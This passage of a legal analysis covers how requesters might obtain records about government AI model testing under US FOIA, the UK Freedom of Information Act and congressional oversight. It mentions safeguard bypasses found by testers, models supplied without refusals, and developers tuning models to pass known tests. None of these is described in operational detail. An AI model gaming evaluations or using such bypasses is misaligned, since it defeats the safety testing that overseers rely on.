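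Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would force the agencies to act before the case ended. It wanted them to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group conceded that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases but cited several that courts had granted because the records would otherwise have arrived too late to be useful, including records about the 2020 census and the first impeachment of President Trump. It argued that new models were passing through the review every few weeks and that Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE depends on.

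By September 15 the two sides had agreed on a narrower request. It still covered the framework's text and the legal authority for both programs. Protect Democracy stopped asking for lists of participating companies and asked instead for documents that identify the trusted partners. It also limited its request for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation to records that officials had given to AI companies.

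The government answered twelve weeks after the original request, which is fast by FOIA standards. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described the answer as a refusal despite the September agreement, but an agreement about what to search for doesn't usually stop an agency from claiming exemptions over what it finds.

### What the government withheld

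ONCD replied for all four agencies with a letter and a Vaughn index of the withheld records. Protect Democracy posted both documents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized them.

| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
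| Draft executive order on AI security, including a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs, naming the trusted partners who could use a covered model before release | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials were approving trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. They were still doing so in mid-September, after Protect Democracy had sued.

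The government offered the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both programs. It listed no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. Officials may never have given companies written terms, or the search may have missed them. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to decide whether the search was adequate. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by November 6.

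### How an "unclassified" framework can become a national security secret

Exemption 1 protects only properly classified records, so the official's remark in August is a problem for the government, but it probably doesn't defeat its claim. The remark was anonymous and revealed nothing about the framework's contents. Leaks to reporters don't count, because the federal appeals court in Washington generally requires an official disclosure of the same specific information to override a valid claim of secrecy, as it held in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990).

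Officials may also have classified the framework after August. The 2009 classification order permits this after a request, unless someone with proper authority has already released the information to the public. Sharing it with a few companies wouldn't necessarily count as a public release. The document must concern one of the subjects listed in the order, such as the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security, and its release must be likely to cause damage that officials can identify or describe.

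It may also be that only part of the framework is secret. The framework might repeat details of the classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it didn't want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. If those are the problem, the usual remedy is to black them out, but the government claimed that it couldn't separate any releasable passage from the seven pages.

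To win, the agencies will need a sworn statement of who classified the framework, when, and at what level. In their letter, they warned of "grave damage to national security", which doesn't exactly match any of the three standards in the classification order: "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. The wording may just be loose drafting, but a judge is entitled to know which level applies.

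The companies' access to the framework is also awkward for the government. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified information. The companies might have sent cleared employees, but if people without clearances read the text on August 4, officials either mishandled a secret or didn't yet consider it one. The emails to AI labs raise the same question, because officials can't send classified information through ordinary email. The government could argue that the individual names are harmless but that the compiled list reveals something new, which the classification order accepts as a reason for secrecy.

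Judges tend to defer to agencies on national security, as the Commerce Department's win in the export blacklist case shows. The government could well persuade a judge that some passages are secret. It will have a harder time justifying withholding the entire document, because officials discussed its general terms with much of the industry.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

In national security cases, Exemption 3 often adds little to Exemption 1. According to the Justice Department's summary of *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a suit against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the judge asked essentially the same question under both exemptions, whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Protect Democracy's case is different because the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing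 Act of 2015, which has nothing to do with intelligence sources.

The Act encourages companies to tell the government and each other about cyber threats, mainly by protecting them from liability. It also requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" shared with the federal government under the Act. An indicator is, roughly, information needed to describe an attack or a security vulnerability. A defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping a threat.

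The framework doesn't fit the secrecy clause well. The government wrote it and shared it with companies, not the other way around, and a set of procedures for reviewing AI models doesn't describe a particular attack or vulnerability. The trusted-partner emails don't fit well either, because a customer's name is neither an indicator nor a defense. The government might argue that labs supplied their customer lists as part of a wider exchange about cybersecurity, but the clause covers only those two types of information, not everything a company shares in such an exchange.

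Congress passed the Act with an expiration date. The Act lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. When Protect Democracy sued, the latest extension ran until September 30, 2026. In August the Senate passed a stopgap that would move the date to December 11, and Protect Democracy expected the House to accept it.

A lapse would probably not force the release of these records. The Act's saving clause keeps its protections in place for information the government obtained under it before expiration, and all 30 records predate September 30. Expiration would affect GOLD EAGLE more, because companies that shared new vulnerabilities would lose the Act's protection from liability, and agencies would need another exemption to keep those reports secret. When GOLD EAGLE launched, a senior official acknowledged that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act.

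### Whether a framework that companies have seen is still internal

The government's letter invoked three privileges under Exemption 5: deliberative process, presidential communications and attorney-client.

The deliberative process privilege protects advice given before a decision, so it shouldn't cover a final framework. The White House official described the framework as complete, and the version in the index is dated July 31. But Forlini reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that companies met on August 4 to review the "current draft", so the government could argue that the July document was still a draft.

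That argument creates another problem, because if companies read the draft, it was no longer purely internal. The *Klamath* ruling would then count against the government, since AI developers have a strong interest of their own in the rules for releasing their products. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on an earlier draft. The government's best response would be to show that officials only described the July text to companies and never gave it to them.

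The presidential communications privilege, which protects communications with the president and close advisers, may be more useful to the government because it can cover final documents. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, the Department of Homeland Security relied on it to withhold an entire report on screening people who enter the country, which a 2017 executive order had called for. But that report was meant for the president, while the framework explains to companies how to deal with the government. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the Washington district court refused to apply the privilege to a presidential directive on global development that the White House had distributed widely within the government. If officials gave companies the framework itself, they shared it even more widely, outside the government.

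The draft executive order is a much better match for Exemption 5. It is presumably an early version of the order that Trump signed nine days later, and it includes a discussion with government lawyers. Protect Democracy could object that the government is hiding its legal basis for an active program, and a 2024 ruling gives that objection some support. ASAP's *Case Law Developments* (2025), a digest for people who handle information requests, reports that the judge was concerned about "secret law" and ruled that the public may see the Office of Legal Counsel's formal opinions resolving disputes between agencies. However, comments on a draft aren't a formal opinion, and the case was on appeal when the digest came out. Protect Democracy would be better off finding a later opinion than fighting for the draft.

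### The trusted partners

The government's argument for withholding the partners' names is stronger. According to the index, officials drew the trusted partners' names from confidential customer lists ONCD had received for national security purposes. A customer list is commercial information, and most companies would not want competitors to see theirs. The names remain the developer's information under Exemption 4 even when an official copies them into an email, for the same reason the contractor's information stayed protected in *Gulf & Western*.

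Protect Democracy can reply that the approval was the government's own decision. The public has good reason to want to know who received early access, especially to check for favoritism. But releasing each name would reveal both the government's decision and the developer's customer, and there is no obvious way to separate the two.

The agencies would still need evidence from each lab that it keeps its customers' names private, and an explanation of the harm that disclosure would cause. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) says the office confirms in its response letters that it has considered foreseeable harm. A judge will probably expect more than a confirmation. The 46 pages also seem unlikely to contain only names. If the emails set out conditions of access, the agencies could release those and black out the partners' names.

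### The case for secrecy and the critics' replies

The administration has not made a detailed public case for secrecy, but part of that case is easy to infer. Foreign spies who wanted to steal an unreleased model could use a list of partners to decide which companies to hack. Developers might be less willing to join a voluntary program if doing so exposed their customers. Executive Order 14409 also calls for terms on confidentiality and protection against insiders. These are decent reasons to withhold names and security arrangements, but weaker reasons to withhold the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review.

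Critics with different views on regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan also found that smaller labs were worried customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models to open ones. But nobody outside the talks could be sure whether open models were eligible for review.

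*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing, but it argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to take the administration's fairness on trust, because the administration has used regulatory power to favor some companies and punish others.

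El-Mallawany also cited an essay by Jake Taylor, whom she described as CAISI's founding director. By her account, Taylor argued that the benefits of trusted, independent testing standards outweigh any risk from disclosing them. One such risk, which the government might reasonably raise, is that developers could tune their models to pass a test they had seen. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold the framework, because the leading developers already know what is in it.

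### What the case means for a request for findings

A judge could order the release of everything Protect Democracy wants without deciding whether an agency may withhold a model's test scores. Anyone who wants those scores needs to file a separate request. A request for scores from the White House review is unlikely to succeed, because the government can more easily justify keeping a result from the classified measuring process secret than a description of how companies submit models. A request for CAISI's unclassified evaluations, which NIST holds, has a better chance.

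The argument about the 2015 Act could still affect those evaluations. If a developer reported a vulnerability to the government under the Act, the agency would have to withhold the report and wouldn't need to show that disclosure would cause harm. That rule could cover some of the developer's technical details in document (b), and the bypass in document (d) if the developer had discovered and reported it. It shouldn't cover a flaw CAISI's own testers found. But if a judge lets the Act cover a framework the government wrote, NIST could try to use the Act to withhold its own scores, even if the testing agreement isn't a CRADA.

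Developers may also try to reuse the argument about trusted partners. If a list that officials derived from company records still belongs to the company, developers could say the same of a score that testers derived from a company's model. The comparison is weak because the list repeats names the company supplied, whereas the score is new information the testers produced.

The framework contains no test findings, but its text would still be useful to someone seeking them. Its confidentiality and nondisclosure terms may show whether officials promised to keep test results private. Such a promise would help a developer in an Exemption 4 dispute. If the terms protect only what the developer supplies, the requester has a better case for releasing what the government found.

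## How to request UK testing records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone, in any country, ask a public authority for information it holds. The Act covers every government department, and therefore AISI.

A requester has a good chance of getting most of the testing agreement, document (a) in the example file. AISI's scores and conclusion, document (c), are harder to predict. The government would struggle to claim that the developer gave it this information in confidence. But it could argue that disclosure would harm the developer's business, national security or relations with the United States, and it would usually have to show that this harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The Information Commissioner and the tribunals appear not to have published a decision on an AISI finding, so the best guide is how they have treated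 other government records.

### Where to send the request

Requests about the AI Security Institute (AISI) now go to the Cabinet Office. AISI belonged to DSIT until July 22, 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and moved the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The government's web page for AISI reflects the move, but AISI's own site still described it as a DSIT directorate in October. Anyone seeking records of an older test should ask the Cabinet Office whether it took over DSIT's files. Authorities must give requesters reasonable advice and assistance.

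The Act gives a right to information, not just to documents, so a requester can ask a question, such as how many unreleased models AISI tested in 2026, as long as the answer is already recorded. It's worth asking for scores in a spreadsheet, because when a request covers a collection of raw factual data, the authority must provide it in a machine-readable form where reasonably practicable, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Data Protection*.

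### Deadlines and the cost limit

The department has 20 working days to answer. It can take longer to weigh the public interest, usually no more than another 20 working days.

A government department can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. The limit is £600, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B FOI E-news, Issue 22*, or 24 hours of work at the standard rate of £25 an hour. Only the time staff spend finding and extracting the information counts towards the limit. In 2006 the government proposed also counting the time officials spend reading and consulting, but it dropped the idea.

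Broad requests often fail at this stage. In September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) for all its current and former agreements with several technology companies, including contracts and memoranda of understanding. The department withheld everything on cost grounds (DCMS, *FOI2025/08916*, 2025). A request for one named testing agreement should avoid this problem.

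Small changes in wording can matter too. In February 2025 DSIT refused a request for the ChatGPT history of its secretary of state, Peter Kyle, because separating his official use from the rest of the file would take too long. It then suggested asking for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses from his official work, a request it could answer within the limit.

Requesters can't count on software to reduce the cost of finding records. One man argued that the Cabinet Office should have used AI to find the records he wanted, but a tribunal found it reasonable for the department not to use it and struck out his appeal, according to *Reasonable for Cabinet Office not to use AI*.

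### Review, complaint, appeal and veto

A requester who gets a refusal first asks the department for an internal review, normally within 40 working days. The department should reply within 20 working days in most cases, but the Act sets no deadline for that reply. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, a First-tier Tribunal case about reports by a Home Office unit, the requester asked for a review on July 18, 2024, and the department replied on January 30, 2025.

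The requester can then complain to the Information Commissioner, ideally within six weeks of the review. Complaining is free, and the Commissioner can read the withheld material and order its release. Either side then has 28 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts. Further appeals go to the Upper Tribunal and deal only with points of law. The ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025) describes legislation that transfers the Commissioner's functions to a new Information Commission.

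Even after a requester wins, a cabinet minister or the Attorney General can veto the release by signing a certificate within 20 working days. Ministers have done this only a handful of times. In *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015), the Supreme Court quashed a veto over letters that Prince Charles had written to ministers, because the Attorney General had simply disagreed with a tribunal that had heard the evidence. The veto applies only to exempt information, so a requester who persuades the Commissioner that no exemption applies is safer than one who wins on the public interest.

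The process is slow, but persistence can get information released even when the final decision goes against the requester. On January 15, 2025, someone asked DSIT for a contractor's report on the general election, written for the department's online disinformation team, and for the number of posts the team had referred to social media companies in June 2024. DSIT refused both requests on national security grounds and said that no part of the report would be safe to release, even with redactions. In October, while the Commissioner was investigating, it released a redacted version of the report and disclosed that the team had referred ten posts. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) upheld the remaining redactions on November 11, almost ten months after the request.

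### Which exemptions the government must weigh

Some exemptions are absolute, so the authority can withhold the information without considering the public interest. Others are qualified, and the authority must disclose the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. If the two are equal, the authority should disclose, as Bird & Bird's *Freedom of Information briefing note* explains.

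| Section | What it covers | Absolute or qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Information that someone already planned to publish | Qualified |
| 22A | Information from continuing research that will lead to a published report, if early release would do harm | Qualified |
| 23 | Information from, or relating to, the intelligence agencies and other listed security bodies | Absolute |
| 24 | Other information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security | Qualified |
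| 27 | Information that would harm relations with another country, or that another country gave in confidence | Qualified |
| 35 | The making of government policy, and communications between ministers | Qualified |
| 36 | Information that would inhibit frank advice or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs | Qualified |
| 41 | Information that someone else gave in confidence | Absolute, but the law of confidence has its own public interest test |
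| 43 | Trade secrets, and information that would harm someone's commercial interests | Qualified |

The public interest balance became somewhat more favorable to the government in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *Department for Business and Trade v Information Commissioner* that an authority may add together the public interests behind several qualified exemptions. The Cabinet Office could therefore argue that a modest risk to a developer's business and a modest risk to relations with the United States together justify withholding records, even if neither would be enough alone.

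The Commissioner judges the public interest balance as it stood when the authority refused the request. So if AISI refuses to release a finding while the developer is still fixing the flaw, a new request after the fix may have a better chance than an appeal.

### Whether the testing agreement is "obtained" information

Section 41 would be the government's strongest exemption for protecting developers, but it applies only if the authority obtained the information from someone else and disclosing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person or another could sue.

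The leading case on agreements is the Information Tribunal's *Derry City Council and The Information Commissioner* (2006). Derry City Council in Northern Ireland owned an airport and had signed an agreement with the airline Ryanair in 1999. When a journalist asked for the agreement in 2005, the council blacked out the financial terms. According to the tribunal's summary, the council argued that the terms were confidential and that disclosing them would harm the regional economy and commercial interests. The tribunal rejected every ground and ordered the council to hand over the terms within 30 days.

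The tribunal concluded that a finished contract between an authority and another party falls outside section 41. It accepted that each party, in a sense, gets information from the other about what it promises to do, but thought that calling this information "obtained" strained the language of the Act. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Withholding “confidential” information under FOI* (2007) took this to mean that a confidentiality clause doesn't bring a contract within section 41, because if the two sides wrote the agreement together, neither obtained it from the other.

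The tribunal's reasoning probably applies to a testing agreement even if, as a developer might argue, it is only a memorandum and not a binding contract. The reasoning depends on the two sides having agreed the terms, which they also do in a memorandum. It may not matter whether the developer insisted on its standard wording, because in a 2008 case about a Department of Health contract, the tribunal reasoned that each side adopts the terms as its own by accepting them.

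The Commissioner still follows this approach. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO tells Olympic legacy body to disclose details of deal* describes a dispute over West Ham United's agreement to use London's Olympic stadium. The club argued that section 41 applied. The Commissioner rejected this argument because the terms were mutually agreed, and ordered their release.

The rule has limits. In *Information Commissioner v Driver and Thanet District Council* (2020), the council had banned live animal exports from its port, lost in court and settled with five exporters. It disclosed the settlement amounts but not the exporters' names. A lower tribunal relied on the Derry case to order the names' release, reasoning that they were part of the agreed terms. The Upper Tribunal disagreed because the council had learned the names from the exporters, and writing them into a contract didn't change that. It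 sent the case back for a new tribunal to decide whether releasing the names would be a breach of confidence.

Section 41 has to be applied to the testing agreement line by line. The promises on access, secrecy and publication are mutual terms, so section 41 shouldn't cover them. A technical schedule describing the developer's systems, or a passage revealing its negotiating position, could qualify as obtained information, according to the ICO's *Information provided in confidence (section 41)* (2017). The developers' names are unlikely to need protection, since the companies have announced their work with AISI themselves.

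### Whether AISI's own findings are "obtained" information

According to the ICO, section 41 doesn't generally cover information an authority generated itself. If a police force sends a department a confidential report and the department adds its own analysis, the department can withhold the report under section 41, but usually not the analysis. US courts make a similar distinction under Exemption 4.

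AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent show how information supplied by a company might be distinguished from information AISI produces itself. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models that don't refuse requests, along with the reasoning of its safety monitor. AISI then found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and the list of them was its own work.

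AISI creates its scores, as CAISI does, but copying a developer's secret into a report doesn't make that information AISI's own. A journalist named Browning asked for the names of companies that had applied to export military goods to Iran, and his lawyer argued that the department had created the information by writing the names in its own records. The tribunal called this "an impossible proposition", and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Upper Tribunal explained that the department "did not create it, or only record it".

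The developer's best reply comes from the ICO's guidance, which says an authority's analysis can fall under section 41 if releasing it would reveal what another person supplied. The ICO gives the example of a psychiatrist's diagnosis, which reveals what the doctor learned from the patient. It also counts an X-ray as information obtained from the patient, even though the hospital takes the picture and the patient may not know what it will show. A developer could similarly argue that safety test results are information obtained from the developer, even though the authority runs the test.

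It's a decent argument, and probably stronger for the raw transcripts, which contain the model's output, than for the overall score. A reader who learns that the safeguards fail in 40% of attempts still doesn't know how they work. Medical records also concern a person's private life, which the law of confidence protects more strongly. A company usually has to show that disclosure would cause harm, but a patient doesn't.

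Even if AISI had "obtained" the finding, the developer would need a confidentiality claim that was likely to succeed. The information must be more than trivial and not already public. The ICO considers that commercial secrets permanently lose their confidentiality once they enter the public domain, so a developer that described an AISI finding in a system card can't claim that the same facts are confidential, though it could still protect details that the card left out. AISI must also have owed the developer a duty of confidence, which depends largely on the testing agreement, and this is another reason to request the agreement first.

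The developer would also have to overcome a public interest defense. The Section 41 exemption is absolute, but the explanatory notes to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000) point out that the law of confidence doesn't always impose a duty of confidence when that would be against the public interest. A serious flaw in a widely used product would be a good case for that defense.

As in the United States, the version of the report that AISI sent to the developer is worth requesting. In a case about property search forms, the ICO found that a department's letter to the Law Society contained nothing obtained from anyone else and that section 41 didn't apply to it. An AISI letter would get the same treatment except where it repeated the developer's technical details. (The ICO expanded its guidance on "obtained" information in April 2025, according to the ICO's *Section 41* (2025), so a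 requester should check the current version before appealing.)

### Commercial harm and voluntary cooperation

Section 43 is more useful to a developer than section 41 because it applies regardless of who produced the information. The government could withhold even a report written entirely by AISI if releasing it would be likely to harm the developer's commercial interests. Poor security scores, for example, could easily drive away some customers.

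The government would need to show how disclosure would cause the harm. In the West Ham case, the Commissioner found that the authority had not shown likely harm, so he did not consider the public interest. The Cabinet Office would also have to explain why releasing one score would be dangerous when UK AISI has already published evaluations of GPT-5.5 and other named models. The obvious answer would be that the unpublished result is worse, but that also strengthens the public interest in disclosure, at least for people deciding whether to use the model.

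The government could also argue that publication would damage AISI itself. Testing is voluntary, and a company that expected its results to be released might stop offering its models. Section 36 covers this kind of harm to the conduct of public affairs, generally on the basis of a minister's reasonable opinion. The government could cite Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on September 1, 2026. Anthropic reportedly gave American testers access before the launch but not AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This shows that AISI can lose access, but it's weak evidence that disclosure would be the cause, because the article links the decision to fears of protectionism among American developers, not to anything AISI had published.

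Section 35 protects policymaking and fits document (e), the memo to officials, more naturally than document (c). Once the government has made its decision, section 35 no longer protects statistics that officials used as background for the policy, and AISI's failure rates might count as statistics. If a memo doesn't relate to making policy, the government has to use section 36 instead, because the two sections can't apply to the same information.

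Officials sometimes choose to publish AISI's communications with ministers. On November 30, 2026, the Prime Minister's Office released a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham the day before. The release doesn't oblige the government to publish the next letter, but it makes it harder to argue that AISI can speak frankly to ministers only if its letters stay secret.

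### How GCHQ could make a finding secret

AISI isn't one of the security bodies listed in section 23, but GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, is. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. The exemption covers information that the listed bodies supplied "directly or indirectly" or that relates to them, as The National Archives explained when it refused a request for intelligence-related records in its own files.

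If GCHQ gives AISI a method of attack and AISI uses it to break a model's safeguards, the method came directly from GCHQ, and the government could argue that the resulting score came from GCHQ indirectly. If GCHQ staff helped run the test, the report might also relate to the agency's work. The government's case would be weaker if AISI did the testing alone and then emailed the score to GCHQ. The email would relate to GCHQ, but it's hard to see why attaching an existing score to it should turn the score into an intelligence record.

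If section 23, which covers information from or about security bodies, applies, the department does not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A minister can also sign a certificate that counts as conclusive proof that the exemption applies, though the requester can challenge it before a tribunal. The simplest way to reduce the risk of refusal is to exclude from the request anything that a security body supplied. The department may then have to release the rest.

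Section 24 covers national security more generally, and AISI's work clearly falls within it. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the institute's new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The legal standard isn't very demanding. In the disinformation case, the Commissioner required a real possibility of harm, but the harm could be indirect and didn't have to be immediate. DSIT also relied on the "mosaic effect", the idea that an enemy could combine several harmless facts into something useful. The Cabinet Office could make the same argument about almost any test result, although the results AISI has already published make it less convincing.

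The department may cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives, so that the requester can't tell whether an intelligence agency took part. It may also refuse to confirm that a test happened. Ministers are already reluctant to confirm tests. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told a member of Parliament that the government doesn't give "a running commentary on models being tested".

Section 27 could apply when AISI works with CAISI. Any scores CAISI sent in confidence are exempt, subject to the public interest test. To withhold AISI's own part of the work, the government would have to show that releasing it would be likely to harm relations with the United States. The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing capability reports makes that easier to argue, because a British release could disclose findings the United States had chosen not to publish.

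### Results that AISI plans to publish

AISI publishes a lot, so it may withhold information on the grounds that a report is coming. Section 22 allows this if someone already intended to publish the information when the request arrived and if waiting is reasonable. The publication date needn't be fixed. The plan must cover the information requested, so a plan to publish something else about the same model isn't enough. For example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents aggregated results from two years of evaluations, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A plan to publish those aggregated results wouldn't justify withholding one model's score under section 22.

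Section 22A, the research exemption, applies while a research program is continuing and someone plans to publish a report on it, even if that report will leave out the requested information. The government must show that early release would be likely to harm the research, the people taking part or the institution. The risk that developers will train their models to pass a known test is a good reason to withhold the questions, but a much weaker reason to withhold a score. The exemption also shouldn't cover a one-off evaluation that AISI finished months ago, unless it belongs to a larger program that is still running.

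### What people have asked about AISI

The public requests about AISI that have come to light concern its events and the government's partnerships, not its test results.

- **September 2024, conference.** The day after AISI announced an invitation-only conference in San Francisco, someone asked how it chose its guests, how much public money would pay for their travel and what the event would cost. The request arrived on September 20 and the department answered on September 27. It disclosed part of the information, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024).
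- **October 2024, conference follow-up.** A further request asked for more detail on the selection. DSIT answered the questions. It explained that AISI looked for people with hands-on experience of technical research or of writing safety frameworks, and it named organizations such as Apollo Research and the Ada Lovelace Institute.
- **March 2026, OpenAI memorandum.** The consultancy Valliance asked about trials under the government's memorandum with OpenAI. DSIT answered that it had "not undertaken any trials", as UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported. This probably referred to trials of OpenAI's products in government, since AISI was testing OpenAI's models throughout.

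These requests show that the department will answer narrow, practical questions about AISI, sometimes within a week. They don't show how it would respond to a request for an unflattering score. The election report is a closer comparison because it contained a government team's sensitive findings, and the department fought its disclosure for months.

### The published memoranda

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with several AI companies. Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Cohere. These memoranda are not the agreements under which AISI tests models, though the two are easy to confuse.

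Anthropic's memorandum of understanding with the UK came first, in February 2025, and is largely about using AI in public services and the wider economy. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) describes a "shared intent" to speed up economic growth and improve people's lives. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reports that the OpenAI memorandum also raises the possibility of a new program with AISI to share technical information and develop safeguards. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published that December, mentions security in its title and puts more emphasis on science.

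Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with AISI. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data, joint publications and research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. The institute presents this work as an addition to the model testing it had already been doing with the company for two years.

The memoranda support cooperation on security but don't appear to set the terms of a test, such as which versions of a model AISI receives, what it must keep secret and who can publish the results. AISI was testing models in 2023, long before the government signed any of the memoranda. The terms must be elsewhere, perhaps in separate contracts or confidentiality agreements.

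A requester who asks for "the agreement with OpenAI" may get only a link to the public memorandum, because the Act doesn't require departments to send information that is already easy to find. The requester should instead ask for the document that governs AISI's access to the company's models before release, and for any confidentiality terms that apply to test results.

### The exemptions applied to the example file

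The UK Act gives the bypass in document (d) more protection than its American counterpart does. It doesn't matter that AISI's testers invented it. The government could argue under section 24 that release would threaten national security, or under section 31 that it would help criminals. It could also use section 38, which Open Rights Group's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* summarizes as covering information that would endanger someone's health or safety. All three exemptions are qualified by a public interest test, but there is little public interest in releasing a working attack.

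The table assumes that AISI ran the test without help from an intelligence agency or a foreign government.

| Document | Exemptions to expect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Testing agreement | 43 for commercially sensitive terms; 41 for technical details from the developer; possibly 24 and 36 | The government should release most of it, including the terms on secrecy and publication |
| (b) Developer's technical details | 41 and 43 | The government withholds nearly all of it |
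| (c) Scores and conclusion | 43, 36 and 24; 22 or 22A if publication is planned or research continues | Uncertain; the requester's chances improve once the developer has released the model and fixed the flaw |
| (d) Method of the bypass | 24, 31 and 38; 41 for the developer's own details | The government withholds the working method, perhaps even after a fix if it might work on other models |
| (e) Internal memo | 35 if it concerns policy, otherwise 36; 24 for sensitive passages | The government withholds recent advice but may have to release statistics and some facts |

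## What Congress can demand from the US institute and what it has obtained

Congress can demand records that FOIA lets NIST keep from the public. An individual member can do little more than request them, but a committee with a subpoena has a strong claim to nearly everything in the example file and can publish what it gets.

From 2023 to December 2026, members of both parties asked about CAISI's funding, staff, silence and role in the White House review, mostly by letter. Their questions do not appear to have made any test result on an American model public. In January 2027 Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas.

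### Why FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress

FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. 552(d)). So NIST can't cite Exemption 4 to withhold the developer's technical details, document (b), from a committee, or Exemption 5 to withhold the internal memo, document (e).

Trade secrecy isn't much of an obstacle either. In *Ashland Oil v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), Ashland tried to stop the commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's estimates of natural gas reserves. The D.C. Circuit let the commission share them, because courts presume that committees will handle confidential material responsibly.

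A record doesn't become public just because Congress has it. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the same court held that the Army could still withhold a memo from a FOIA requester after giving it to a congressman. A requester therefore can't obtain document (c), the scores and conclusion, by pointing out that a committee has read it.

The Justice Department reads "Congress" in 552(d) to mean the two chambers and their committees. Each chamber holds the power to investigate and delegates it to committees, not to individual members. In 2017 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that individual members, including a committee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member), can't conduct oversight on their own authority. On this reading, a letter from a senator acting alone has about the same legal force as anyone else's FOIA request, although agencies often answer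 as a courtesy.

### The tools short of a subpoena

The table lists the main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Who can start it | Does it bind the agency? | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | No | Only if someone publishes the reply |
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee chair | Not without a subpoena | Yes, unless the session is closed |
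| Spending instruction | The appropriations committees, or Congress as a whole | Only if it is in the text of the law | Depends on the instruction |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit | Congress or a committee; in practice a chair or ranking member can ask | GAO has a legal right to most records | Usually, without the confidential parts |
| Inspector general review | The inspector general, sometimes at a member's request | The inspector general has a legal right to the department's records | Usually, without the confidential parts |
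| Resolution of inquiry | Any House member, but the House must adopt it | No | The vote is public, but the documents may not be |
| Committee subpoena | The chair or the committee | Yes | Only if the committee publishes |

An agency can answer a letter late or answer a different question from the one asked. A hearing is harder to avoid, but the chair chooses the subject and most of the witnesses. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask the chairman for a hearing on AI policy with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Witnesses can also say that an answer is classified and offer a private briefing.

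The appropriations committees set CAISI's budget every year and can attach instructions, for example that NIST must report on its evaluations within 90 days. Agencies usually comply because they will need money again the next year. But the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that instructions in a committee report aren't legally binding. Instructions in the text of a spending law are binding, though the president must sign that law or Congress must override his veto. In June 2026 a $20 million ceiling the committees had set stopped House members from adding more money for CAISI to a bill, Transformer reported.

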